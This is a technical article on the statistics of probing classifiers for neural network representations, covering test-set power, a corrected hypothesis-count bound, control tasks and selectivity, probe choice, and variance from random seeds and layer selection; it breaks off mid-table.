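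Card and colleagues found that several popular benchmarks were too small to reliably detect the improvements that researchers claimed on them. SST-2, the sentiment benchmark in Meyoyan and Del Corro's study, has a test set of 1,821 items. A gain over the best model of the time had to be about 1.02 points to be detected with 80% power, but the papers that claimed improvements reported an average gain of 0.57 points. On a benchmark with 390,965 test items, a gain of 0.11 points was enough. These comparisons were between complete models, but the same arithmetic applies to probes.

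They also warn against computing an experiment's power from its own observed difference. That difference contains the same noise as the p-value, so the calculation adds no independent information. The difference used in a power calculation should come from earlier data or from a judgement about the smallest difference that would matter.

Power matters just as much for claims that two representations are equally good, because a non-significant result from a small test set is compatible with a large difference. In their EEG study, Johny and Sankoorikal called a comparison equivalent only when the data ruled out effects larger than 3 points.

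### Simulated power for probes

Zhu and colleagues applied this approach to probing. They used four encoders (BERT, SBERT, InferSent and GloVe) and four tasks from SentEval, a collection of sentence classification tasks with 120,000 labelled sentences each. The tasks included recognising a sentence's tense and detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. For each configuration, they trained probes on subsets of different sizes with five random seeds, tuned the learning rate and batch size, and estimated the power to distinguish that configuration from another.

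| Comparison | Task | Test sentences needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a corrupted BERT | Swapped words | 256 |
| GloVe with and without added noise (variance 0.1) | Tense | 1,024 |
| GloVe with and without added noise (variance 0.03) | Tense | Up to 16,384 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) |
| Logistic regression and a small neural network | Sentence length | 3,072 |
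| Logistic regression and a small neural network | Swapped words | More than about 16,400 |

Corrupting BERT by training it for 200 steps on text with scrambled words lowered its score on the swapped-words task by roughly 9 to 15 points, so a few hundred sentences were enough to detect the damage. On tense, BERT and GloVe differed by 3 to 5 points in most subsets. By the formula above, detecting a gap of 3.5 points takes about 640 to 1,900 test items, depending on how often exactly one of the two probes is right. This is consistent with the finding that 1,024 sentences were too few and 4,096 were enough.

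The last row is harder to explain by test size alone. With 16,384 test sentences, the two kinds of probe differed by 1.3 points on average. A consistent difference of that size should be detectable with about 14,000 items, even if exactly one of the two probes is right on 30% of them. Perhaps each probe did better in some runs, in which case adding test items would not help.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of test set size, because every subset had four times as many training sentences as test sentences. The comparison of BERT and GloVe on 4,096 test sentences used probes trained on 16,384 sentences, and the comparison on 1,024 used probes trained on 4,096. Some of the extra power could come from the larger training sets, since the performance gap between two representations can change with the amount of training data.

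### A formula for the number of training examples

Zhu and colleagues also proposed using a small pilot study to calculate how much training data a comparison needs. They used a standard result from learning theory about a learner that chooses from a finite set of classifiers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) derive it in *Understanding Machine Learning*.

For any single classifier chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on $n$ training examples differs from its true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If there are $|H|$ possible classifiers, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most $|H|$ times as large. If it happens for none of them, the classifier with the fewest training errors has a true error rate at most $2\varepsilon$ above that of the best classifier in the set. Setting the total probability of failure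 to $\delta$ and solving for $2\varepsilon$ gives

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \;\le\; B = \sqrt{\frac{2\left(\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the true error rate, $\hat f$ is the classifier with the fewest training errors and $f^*$ is the best one in the set. The bound $B$ is an upper limit on the estimation gap.

Each of the two probes in a comparison has its own estimation gap. If the pilot study finds a difference of $\Delta$ between them, the researcher needs enough training data for the two bounds together to be no larger than $\Delta$. This requires

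$$n \ge \frac{8\left(\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\delta = 10^{-8}$ and the paper's value for $|H|$, this formula reproduces the published recommendations. For example, a pilot difference of 13.1 points between BERT and its corrupted version gives a recommendation of 22,263 training sentences.

### Counting the possible probes

A linear probe on a representation with $D$ entries has $D+1$ parameters, counting the constant. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, each can take $2^{32}$ values. The paper counts the possible probes as

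$$|H| = 2^{32}\times(D+1)$$

This multiplies the number of values by the number of parameters, but the parameters can take their values independently, so the number of values has to be raised to that power. A lock with two dials of ten digits has 100 combinations, although $10\times 2$ is only 20. The correct count is

$$|H| = \left(2^{32}\right)^{D+1} = 2^{32(D+1)}$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this count, with 64 bits per parameter, to apply the same bound to classifiers stored on a computer. Cherkaev, Tai and colleagues (2019) also count $2^{bd}$ linear models with $d$ parameters of $b$ bits each in *Learning In Practice*.

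The correction makes an enormous difference. Take a representation with 4,096 entries, 65,536 training examples and $\delta = 10^{-8}$:

| | ln\|H\| | Bound on the estimation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published count | 30.5 | 0.039 |
| Corrected count | 90,874 | 1.67 |

A bound of 0.039 would guarantee that the probe's accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the best a linear probe can achieve. The corrected bound of 1.67 gives no information about the probe, because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. The corrected bound falls below 1 only with more than about 182,000 training examples, and reaching 0.039 takes about 120 million.

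The published count also makes the size of the probe almost irrelevant, which should have looked suspicious. On BERT's representations, the study's small neural network has 15,401 parameters and logistic regression has 769, yet under the published count the network would need only 6% more training examples for the same bound. With the corrected count, the bound is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{D/n}$, like Bottou and Bousquet's bound.

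Even with the corrected count, the formula does not give a usable recommendation. For BERT and corrupted BERT, it would require about 7.9 million training sentences, although the simulations reached sufficient power with 1,024. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains why such bounds are loose. The derivation treats every classifier as a separate opportunity for error, but two probes that differ by 0.00001 in one weight make almost identical predictions. The bound also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, whereas logistic regression minimises the cross-entropy loss.

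Zhu and colleagues checked their recommendations against the simulated power results, and the recommended sizes for distinguishing encoders all had sufficient power. But this check could only detect recommendations that were too small. For BERT and corrupted BERT, any size of 1,024 or more would have passed, and the recommendations ranged from about 17,000 to 50,000. For BERT and GloVe, every recommendation was larger than the 120,000 sentences in the dataset.

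The error does not affect the simulated power results, which don't depend on the count. They are still useful examples of how many sentences particular comparisons needed. The paper's theoretical bounds for control tasks and description length use the same formula, so they have the same problem. As of February 2026, no correction appeared in the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, or on Zhu's web page about the paper.

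### Recommendations from a noisy pilot

Even with a better bound, the formula would be unstable because it divides by the square of the difference found in the pilot study. For BERT and GloVe on tense, the recommendations were as follows:

| Test sentences in the pilot | Difference between the probes | Recommended training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.4 points | 324,563 |
| 256 | 4.9 points | 158,315 |
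| 1,024 | 3.6 points | 303,516 |
| 4,096 | 0.9 points | 4,600,037 |
| 16,384 | 3.2 points | 373,513 |

The largest recommendation is 29 times the smallest, although the encoders, the task and the type of probe were the same. Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation to some probes training badly. A larger pilot does not necessarily help, since the most extreme recommendation came from the second-largest pilot.

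If two configurations are equally good, the measured difference approaches zero as the pilot grows, and the recommended size increases without limit. For logistic regression and the small neural network on swapped words, the recommended sizes reached 7.8 million sentences, and the researchers call these sizes meaningless.

A researcher can avoid much of this instability by choosing the smallest difference worth detecting and using the pilot only to estimate how often exactly one probe is right. If exactly one probe is right on 20% of the items in a 500-item pilot, for instance, that estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Using 18% or 22% instead changes the required number of test items by only a tenth.

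## Type and size of the probe

Two kinds of probe may rank the same two representations in opposite orders, because each kind can use only certain patterns in the activations. This may happen even when there are enough test items to show that one representation scores higher with a given kind of probe.

### What each type can pick up

| Probe | How it classifies an example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
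| Linear, such as logistic regression | By the side of a flat boundary on which the example falls | Properties that depend on combinations of entries |
| MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) | By computing new features from the entries and drawing a flat boundary between those | Patterns too complex for its size or its training data |
| Nearest neighbour | By the labels of the most similar training examples | Properties in low-variance directions, which hardly affect similarity |
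| Difference in means | By its position along the line between the two class averages | Properties that leave the averages equal, and noise that other entries could cancel |
| Attention | By weighting the tokens and classifying the weighted average | Signals for which it has too little data to learn the weights |

Suppose two entries of an activation vector are each +1 or −1 at random, and a property holds when they differ. Both classes have the same average, so a difference-in-means probe has no direction to use, and logistic regression does no better than guessing. But an MLP with a few hidden units can separate the classes perfectly.

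Difference-in-means can also fail when a linear boundary separates the classes. Let the first entry be +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and let the second entry be that same noise alone. The class averages differ only in the first entry, so difference-in-means gives the second no weight and has an AUROC of about 0.68. Logistic regression can subtract the second entry from the first, which removes the noise and separates the classes completely.

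Attention helps when a property shows up at only a few tokens. If it affects one token out of 100, averaging over all of them divides the signal by 100 but independent noise by only 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio is a tenth of what it is at the affected token.

These differences don't always change a ranking. For instance, linear and nearest-neighbour probes gave almost identical rankings of the 26 image encoders in Marks and colleagues' benchmark.

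A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network, although researchers often choose linear probes because they seem strict. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed functions of two hidden numbers into a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. The two numbers explained only about 20% of the variance in the random network's features, compared with 99% in a network trained with weight decay to output them. A successful linear probe therefore shows that a property is linearly readable, but the property may account for little of what the representation contains.

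### Control tasks

A flexible probe may score highly by learning the task from its training labels, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for each word's part of speech, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 possible tags.

The control task assigns each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and uses that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Run" might be tagged as a preposition throughout the corpus, whether a sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying the word from its representation and memorising the word's tag.

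The memorised tags also work on new sentences, because most of the words in those sentences occur in the training data. An ordinary test score therefore cannot reveal this kind of memorisation, and a penalty that prevents overfitting may do little to reduce it. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity instead, the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer.

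| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags varies by only half a point, while selectivity ranges from 4.1 to 33.0. With 1,024 entries per word, the large MLP has more than a million weights and the small one about 11,000. The small MLP must compress each word's representation to ten numbers. It can still predict real parts of speech well because words with the same tag tend to have similar representations, whereas random tags have no such pattern.

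Dropout was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, but it made the MLPs slightly less selective on this task. Early stopping did not help either. Training on fewer sentences worked for parts of speech, and the right amount of weight decay could also raise selectivity without much loss of accuracy. But no method worked across a broad range of settings. Hewitt and Liang chose the best settings by hand, using the same development data scores they report, so these results may be slightly optimistic.

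Their second task was to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. In its control version, every occurrence of a word pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last one, according to a random choice made once for that word. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0 and 82.4, which gives a selectivity of 6.6. (The text of the paper gives 16.7, but that is the result with dropout.)

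### Two layers of ELMo

A linear probe for parts of speech on ELMo has higher accuracy on the first layer than on the second (97.2 versus 96.6), but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which would raise their accuracy on both the real and the random tags.

The second layer's higher selectivity does not establish that it represents parts of speech better. Selectivity falls when a representation makes word identity easier to extract, even if it represents grammar equally well. The same linear probe scored 71.2 on the random tags with the first layer and 65.2 with the second, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

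*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more extreme case. Its probe, which uses a prompt to make the language model itself produce the label, reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if the accuracy on random tags came only from the probe, the probe should be able to learn those tags from any representation.

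The result also depends on how a study assigns the random labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original method and gives each distinct word one tag. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels on inputs. If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, nothing memorised in training would help on the test set. Control accuracy would then be close to chance for any probe, and selectivity would be roughly accuracy minus a constant.

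Control labels can test for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching (transplanting) a state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising position. One control task gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

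That study fitted each control probe with the penalty chosen for the real probe. This keeps the two probes equally flexible, but the best penalty for the real labels may work poorly for the control labels. Choosing the control probe's penalty separately could raise the control score and lower the selectivity, so a paper should report whether it reused the real probe's penalty or chose a separate one.

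### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

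Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but the expected cross-entropy loss of any probe $q$ on new data, $H_q(T\mid R)$, is at least as large. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the representation contains about the property. If $H(T)$ is 3 bits and two probes have losses of 0.8 and 0.5 bits, the lower bounds are 2.2 and 2.5 bits. Both are valid, but the probe with the lower loss gives the tighter bound.

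Pimentel and colleagues argue that restricting a probe to make it selective only worsens the estimate of how much information the representation contains about the structure. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the structure, because the probe can use only information that the representation contains. Choosing the probe with the lowest loss on new data already penalizes overfitting, but that probe may not have the highest accuracy.

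Comparing representations is still difficult, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the difference in information. Each probe may fall short by a different amount. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own measure, which compares BERT's representations with embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Their estimate of the difference can be negative, which is impossible for the true difference. They found more information about parts of speech in BERT than in the fixed vectors in only 5 of 11 languages. For dependency labels, they found more in BERT in every language they analysed, but at most 12% more.

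Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if BERT never gives two different inputs the same representation, its representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentences. By the same reasoning, all layers that keep inputs distinct contain the same amount, so mutual information cannot be used to rank them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

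Pimentel and colleagues want to know how much the best possible probe could learn about a property from the representation, and restricting the probe makes this harder to measure. Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of a high score comes from the way the representation is organised. In the earlier example, the property holds when two entries differ. A layer that stores the property this way contains as much information about it as a layer that stores it in a single entry, but a linear probe can read it only from the second layer.

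The choice of probe depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know whether any detector could work should try strong probes, because a strong probe may succeed where a weak one fails. Testing whether a property is more linearly accessible in one layer than in another requires a linear probe, and a higher score from an MLP doesn't count against that claim.

In practice, control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' comparison may disagree less than the arguments for them suggest. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) found that the two methods have the same error terms, apart from irrelevant ones, and largely agreed on which probes to select. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures description length, and presents this as needing no tuning for selectivity.

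### Seven sentence encoders and four classifiers

The dispute matters most if changing the classifier also changes which representation scores highest. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) tested this on seven sentence encoders. Three combined word vectors without further training: a plain average, a combination of averages, minima and maxima, and a recurrent network with random weights. The other four were InferSent, QuickThought, LASER and BERT.

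They used nine English tasks, including sentence length, swapped words, syntax tree depth and subject-verb agreement. For each task, they trained logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees by majority vote) and naive Bayes on training sets of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples. They tested every probe on 10,000 sentences and tuned the settings of every classifier except naive Bayes.

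To compare two setups, they correlated the seven encoders' scores under one with those under the other, and averaged the correlations over the nine tasks. When only the number of training examples changed, the average correlation was between 0.81 and 0.85 for logistic regression, the MLP and the random forest, and 0.67 for naive Bayes. The lowest value for a single pair of sizes was 0.29, also for naive Bayes.

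Changing the classifier had a larger effect. The next table gives the average and lowest correlations over all combinations of training sizes.

| Classifiers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.790 | 0.481 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.640 | 0.406 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.632 | 0.492 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.320 | 0.029 |
| MLP and naive Bayes | 0.236 | −0.043 |
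| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.197 | −0.057 |

Naive Bayes treats the entries of a representation as independent within each class. Sentence vectors usually have many correlated entries, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence repeatedly and cannot use one entry to cancel noise in another. This may explain why its results agree so little with those of logistic regression, although the two sets of results were closer with 100,000 examples.

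Eger and colleagues then looked for the setup whose rankings best matched the consensus of all the others. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples scored highest, at 7.6 out of a possible 9, followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3) and the random forest with 100,000 (7.2). The least stable training sizes were 2,000 and 100,000. SentEval, the benchmark that supplied six of the tasks, uses 100,000 by default.

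The instability at 100,000 may come from the choice of training set sizes. Each size was measured by its agreement with the other sizes, and 10,000 and 20,000 lie in the middle of the range. These two differ from the other sizes by an average factor of about 3.6 (geometric mean), compared with about 10 for 2,000 and 100,000. If rankings changed gradually as the training set grew, the middle sizes would look the most stable simply because of their position. The largest size is also not unstable for every classifier, since the random forest did well at 100,000.

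The correlations are rough because each uses only seven encoders. Eger and colleagues set a correlation to zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With seven points, this sets every correlation weaker than about 0.55 to zero, and the usual threshold of 0.05 would do the same to those weaker than about 0.75. The average of 0.197 includes these zeros, so it could come from strong agreement on a few tasks and zeros on the rest.

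A ranking can also be wrong even when most setups agree on it, because the setups may share a weakness. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking their stable region for a "region of truth". They also applied logistic regression with roughly 10,000 examples to Turkish, Russian and Georgian, where the encoders' results mostly had little or no correlation with those in English. They say this calls the stable region into question.

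### Larger probes for speech

Speech researchers often compare encoders with SUPERB, a benchmark that prescribes one simple probe for each task. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) tested nine encoders with two sets of probes, the first based on SUPERB's. Most of the tasks are speech recognition, in which the probe transcribes what a speaker said.

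| Task | First probe | Second probe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | Recurrent network | Conformer | 0.97 |
| Speaker verification | X-vector network | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.75 |
| Intent of a command | Linear, on averaged features | Recurrent network | 0.66 |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | Recurrent network | Two-layer network | 0.62 |
| Speech recognition, Buckeye | Recurrent network | ContextNet | 0.56 |
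| Emotion | Linear, on averaged features | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.22 |
| Speech recognition, Basque | Recurrent network | Two-layer network | 0.15 |

(For emotion, the paper lists 0.34 as the rank correlation and 0.22 as the ordinary one, but its accuracies give the reverse.)

On Buckeye, a collection of spontaneous English speech, changing the probe moved the encoder WavLM Large from fourth place to first, but only when the probe worked without a separate language model. With one, WavLM Large came first under both probes. On LibriSpeech, the exception to the general pattern, a third probe again gave almost the same ranking. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the encoders are biased towards this dataset, which their developers regularly use for pretraining.

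Larger probes often helped small encoders more. On emotion, a linear probe scored higher with the large version of each of four encoders than with its smaller version. When the probe was ECAPA-TDNN, a network with attention and more than seven million parameters, the smaller version scored higher for three of the four. On intent, the average gap between the large and small versions fell from 14.2 points to 3.3.

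The type of probe also affected which layers seemed to matter. Every probe received a weighted sum of all the encoder's layers and learned the weights during training. For emotion, the linear probe relied on a single high layer, whereas ECAPA-TDNN used several layers, including early ones. When ECAPA-TDNN had to use the linear probe's layer weights, its average accuracy fell from about 73% to 69% across the four encoders tested. The linear probe did equally well with either set of weights. A researcher who used these weights to find which layers encode emotion would get a different answer from each probe.

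Zaiem and colleagues argue for larger probes, but their baseline results support some of Hewitt and Liang's concern. As a baseline, they trained both sets of probes on spectrograms, a standard description of sound that needs no pretrained encoder. On emotion recognition, the larger probe raised accuracy by 17 points with spectrograms and by 5 points on average with the encoders, so the encoders' advantage shrank from 19 points to 7. On speaker verification, two encoders did worse than spectrograms with the larger probe.

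For Welsh and Basque, the study's second probe was much smaller than the first, but the architectures also differed in whether they could use the order of sounds. With ECAPA-TDNN, five of the nine encoders scored between 71.3% and 72.6% on emotion, so chance could easily have changed their order.

### Medical answers in four styles

Studies of recent language models often choose between logistic regression and difference-in-means probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compared how well the two distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions, using four models with two to eight billion parameters. A language model had rewritten 500 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an informal internet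 post.

They trained both probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and compared them at the same layer of each model. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Test style | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Internet post | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 |

All of these results except the textbook row include rewritten versions of questions that the probes saw in training. On new questions only, difference-in-means led by 0.070 on clinical notes, which use fragments and abbreviations and differ most from textbook prose.

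The type of probe also affects comparisons between models. On clinical notes, logistic regression gives an AUROC of 0.659 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.588 for Gemma-3-4B, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. With difference-in-means, the scores are 0.692 and 0.700. Only logistic regression supports the conclusion that the smaller model represents correctness better on clinical notes.

Mishra and colleagues report that changing the style lowers the AUROC by 0.095 on average for logistic regression and 0.075 for difference-in-means, but the two figures appear to use different rules for choosing the layer. The logistic regression figure uses the best layer for each style, which requires labelled data in that style, while the difference-in-means figure seems to use the layer that was best on textbook prose. Under that stricter rule, the drop for logistic regression is 0.160, so the difference between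 the probes may be 0.085 rather than 0.020.

They attribute the advantage of difference-in-means on clinical notes to L2 regularisation, which they say makes logistic regression put too much weight on the textbook examples. Their experiment does not isolate this cause, because every logistic regression probe used C = 1 and the two methods differ in more than the penalty. A stronger penalty should in fact bring the logistic regression direction closer to the difference-in-means direction.

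Too little regularisation is at least as plausible an explanation. The training set had 800 examples and the representations had 2,304 to 4,096 entries, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels. With a weak penalty, logistic regression could have relied on correlations that hold in textbook prose but not in clinical notes. Varying C at a fixed layer would test this. If the AUROC on clinical notes rose as the penalty grew stronger, that would rule out an overly strong penalty as the cause.

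Mishra and colleagues found that an MLP with 128 hidden units beat logistic regression by 0.037 on average, and that the two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. They conclude that the signal is mostly linear. But 800 examples are few for learning a nonlinear pattern in thousands of dimensions, and overlapping intervals do not show that two probes are equally good.

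They also trained probes on shuffled labels and found an average AUROC of 0.488. This rules out some errors in the procedure, but it is not a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because shuffled labels contain no rule that a probe could learn and apply to the test set. A word-count baseline was more informative. Correct answers tended to be longer in the rewritten data, and word count alone gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77. On the original exam answers, where word count barely predicted correctness, logistic regression still reached an AUROC of 0.653.

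### Predicting fine-tuning results

None of these comparisons has an outside standard for which probe is right. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) uses one. It tests how well probe scores predict a model's performance after fine-tuning, which is further training of the whole model on a particular task. The study covered 25 language models, including five pretrained models and versions of four of them that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled text.

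One study probed 12 layers of each model for seven linguistic properties, using seven classifiers. It then predicted performance on six fine-tuning tasks from the probe accuracies and compared the prediction error with the error from using random numbers as inputs. Choosing the most accurate classifier for each layer and property reduced the error by 67.2% on average. Always using an MLP with 20 hidden units reduced it by 69.5%, a random forest with 100 trees by 69.0%, and logistic regression by 66.0%.

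These differences are too small to establish a best classifier. Zhu and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of about 7 points for one of the tasks. The results also come from a search for the best inputs. Most of the best predictions used three of the 84 available probe scores. There are 95,284 such combinations, and with only 25 related models, some will fit well by chance. Still, choosing the most accurate probe brought no clear advantage. This may be because a strong probe can score almost equally well on every model, which leaves little variation for predicting fine-tuning performance.

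## Random seeds, data splits and the choice of layer

Two runs of a probing study can give different scores even with the same type of probe and the same settings. The scores depend on which examples the researcher happens to collect, how the researcher splits them into training, validation and test sets, the order in which the optimiser processes them, and the probe's initial weights. They also depend on the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) used to train the probed model, because training the same architecture with a different seed produces different activations. The model's seed is not a probe setting, but a finding from a model trained with one seed may not hold for models trained the same way with other seeds.

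### Initial weights

Neither the initial weights nor the order of the examples can affect the score of a linear probe with an L2 penalty if training converges, because the loss has only one minimum. Both can affect the score if training stops early.

An MLP's loss is not convex and has many minima. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, gives a different set of weights that makes exactly the same predictions. Halfway between the two sets, both units have the same weights, so the network effectively has one fewer unit and usually fits worse. A convex loss could not be higher at that midpoint than at both ends. Some minima are worse than others, and the initial weights influence which one the optimiser reaches.

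An attention probe learns which tokens to weight and what to look for in them at the same time, so if it starts with most of its weight on uninformative tokens, it learns little from the informative ones and may never shift its weight to them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares 100 seeds for each type of probe, using a weighted average of error rates as the test loss. Every training step used the whole training set, so the order of examples could not cause differences between seeds. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss instead of the median seed cut the test loss by an average of 0.008 across probe types, with a median reduction of 0.003. The type of probe mattered more. With median seeds, the test loss was 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 0.025 for the best type. The seed that did best on the test data often had a much lower test loss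 than the seed with the lowest validation loss.

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) retrained 864 linear and MLP probes with the same seed and reproduced every accuracy exactly. The only differences came from changes in the numerical precision and batch size used to extract the activations. But a fixed seed gives only one of the possible results, and the study did not measure how much the scores would change with other seeds.

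### How large each source is

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five deep learning tasks, with 200 seeds for most sources. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of examples. Repeating the hyperparameter search with a different seed or a slightly shifted grid caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

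Most of these experiments trained or fine-tuned whole networks, so the proportions may not hold for probes on frozen activations. Training a linear probe with a penalty to convergence removes the variance from initial weights and example order, but not the variance from the data. On the three classification tasks, the standard error from the size of the test set roughly matched the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues observed when they resampled the data. The test items may therefore have contributed more of that variation than the training examples.

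*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) measured how both the probe's seed and the model's seed affect probe scores. The study probed transformers for the state of a board game or of a simulated world of moving discs. Refitting a linear probe with six to ten seeds, which varied its initial weights and data split, changed its score by at most 0.0007. Retraining the transformer with a different seed changed it by at most 0.004. Each probe had about 1.2 million training examples, so we expect much more variation in a study with a few hundred.

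In *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of language model agents, the AUROC of a logistic regression probe had a standard deviation of at most 0.006 over three seeds. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to six times the measured value.

### The seed of the probed model

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten training runs for each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, at many points during pretraining. For a given model size, the probe scores followed much the same path whatever the seed.

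The models differed more than these scores suggest. On multiple-choice questions, models of the same size, trained identically except for the seed, agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. A researcher who had only one of those two models might have mistaken its peculiarities for properties of Pythia.

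Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, found that diagnostic results varied among five BERT-base models and among five BERT-large models, although the models of each size differed only in their seed. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher likelihood to stereotyped sentences than to their opposites. BERT-base did so in 57.1% of cases, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across seeds. For the 105 examples about religion, the standard deviation was 8.0 points. On SEAT, which compares the angles between sentence vectors, some associations changed sign between seeds. After fine-tuning on sentiment, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy was only 0.3 points.

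Aribandi and colleagues call these tests probes, but none of them involves training a classifier on activations, so the figures do not apply to probing as this article defines it. Nor do the results in *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which introduced 25 versions of BERT with different seeds and compared them after fine-tuning.

Sellam and colleagues also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which works for probes. In each repetition, the researcher draws model seeds with replacement, separately draws test items with replacement, and averages the scores of the drawn models on the drawn items. The spread over many repetitions reflects chance variation from both the seeds and the test items. To compare two layers of the same models, the researcher uses the same draw for both layers.

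Training more probes on one model cannot replace training more models. Suppose that the model's seed shifts the score with a standard deviation of 1 point and the probe's seed with one of 0.5 points. The average of 20 probes on a single model then has a standard error of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25/20}$, or about 1.0 points, as an estimate for all models trained this way. One probe on each of five models gives $\sqrt{1.25/5}$, or 0.5 points. (Both figures leave out the error from the test items.)

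### The best of 32 layers

Many studies train a probe at every layer and report the best score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the probe at each layer has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the 32 errors is on average 2.07 standard deviations above zero, so the best layer will have a measured AUROC of about 0.84.

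As in a hyperparameter search, testing every candidate on the same items reduces this bias, because an error that all layers share moves the whole curve up or down without helping any layer to win. If the errors of every pair of layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected best score is

$$0.80 + 2.07\times 0.02\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Correlation between the layers' errors | Expected best AUROC |
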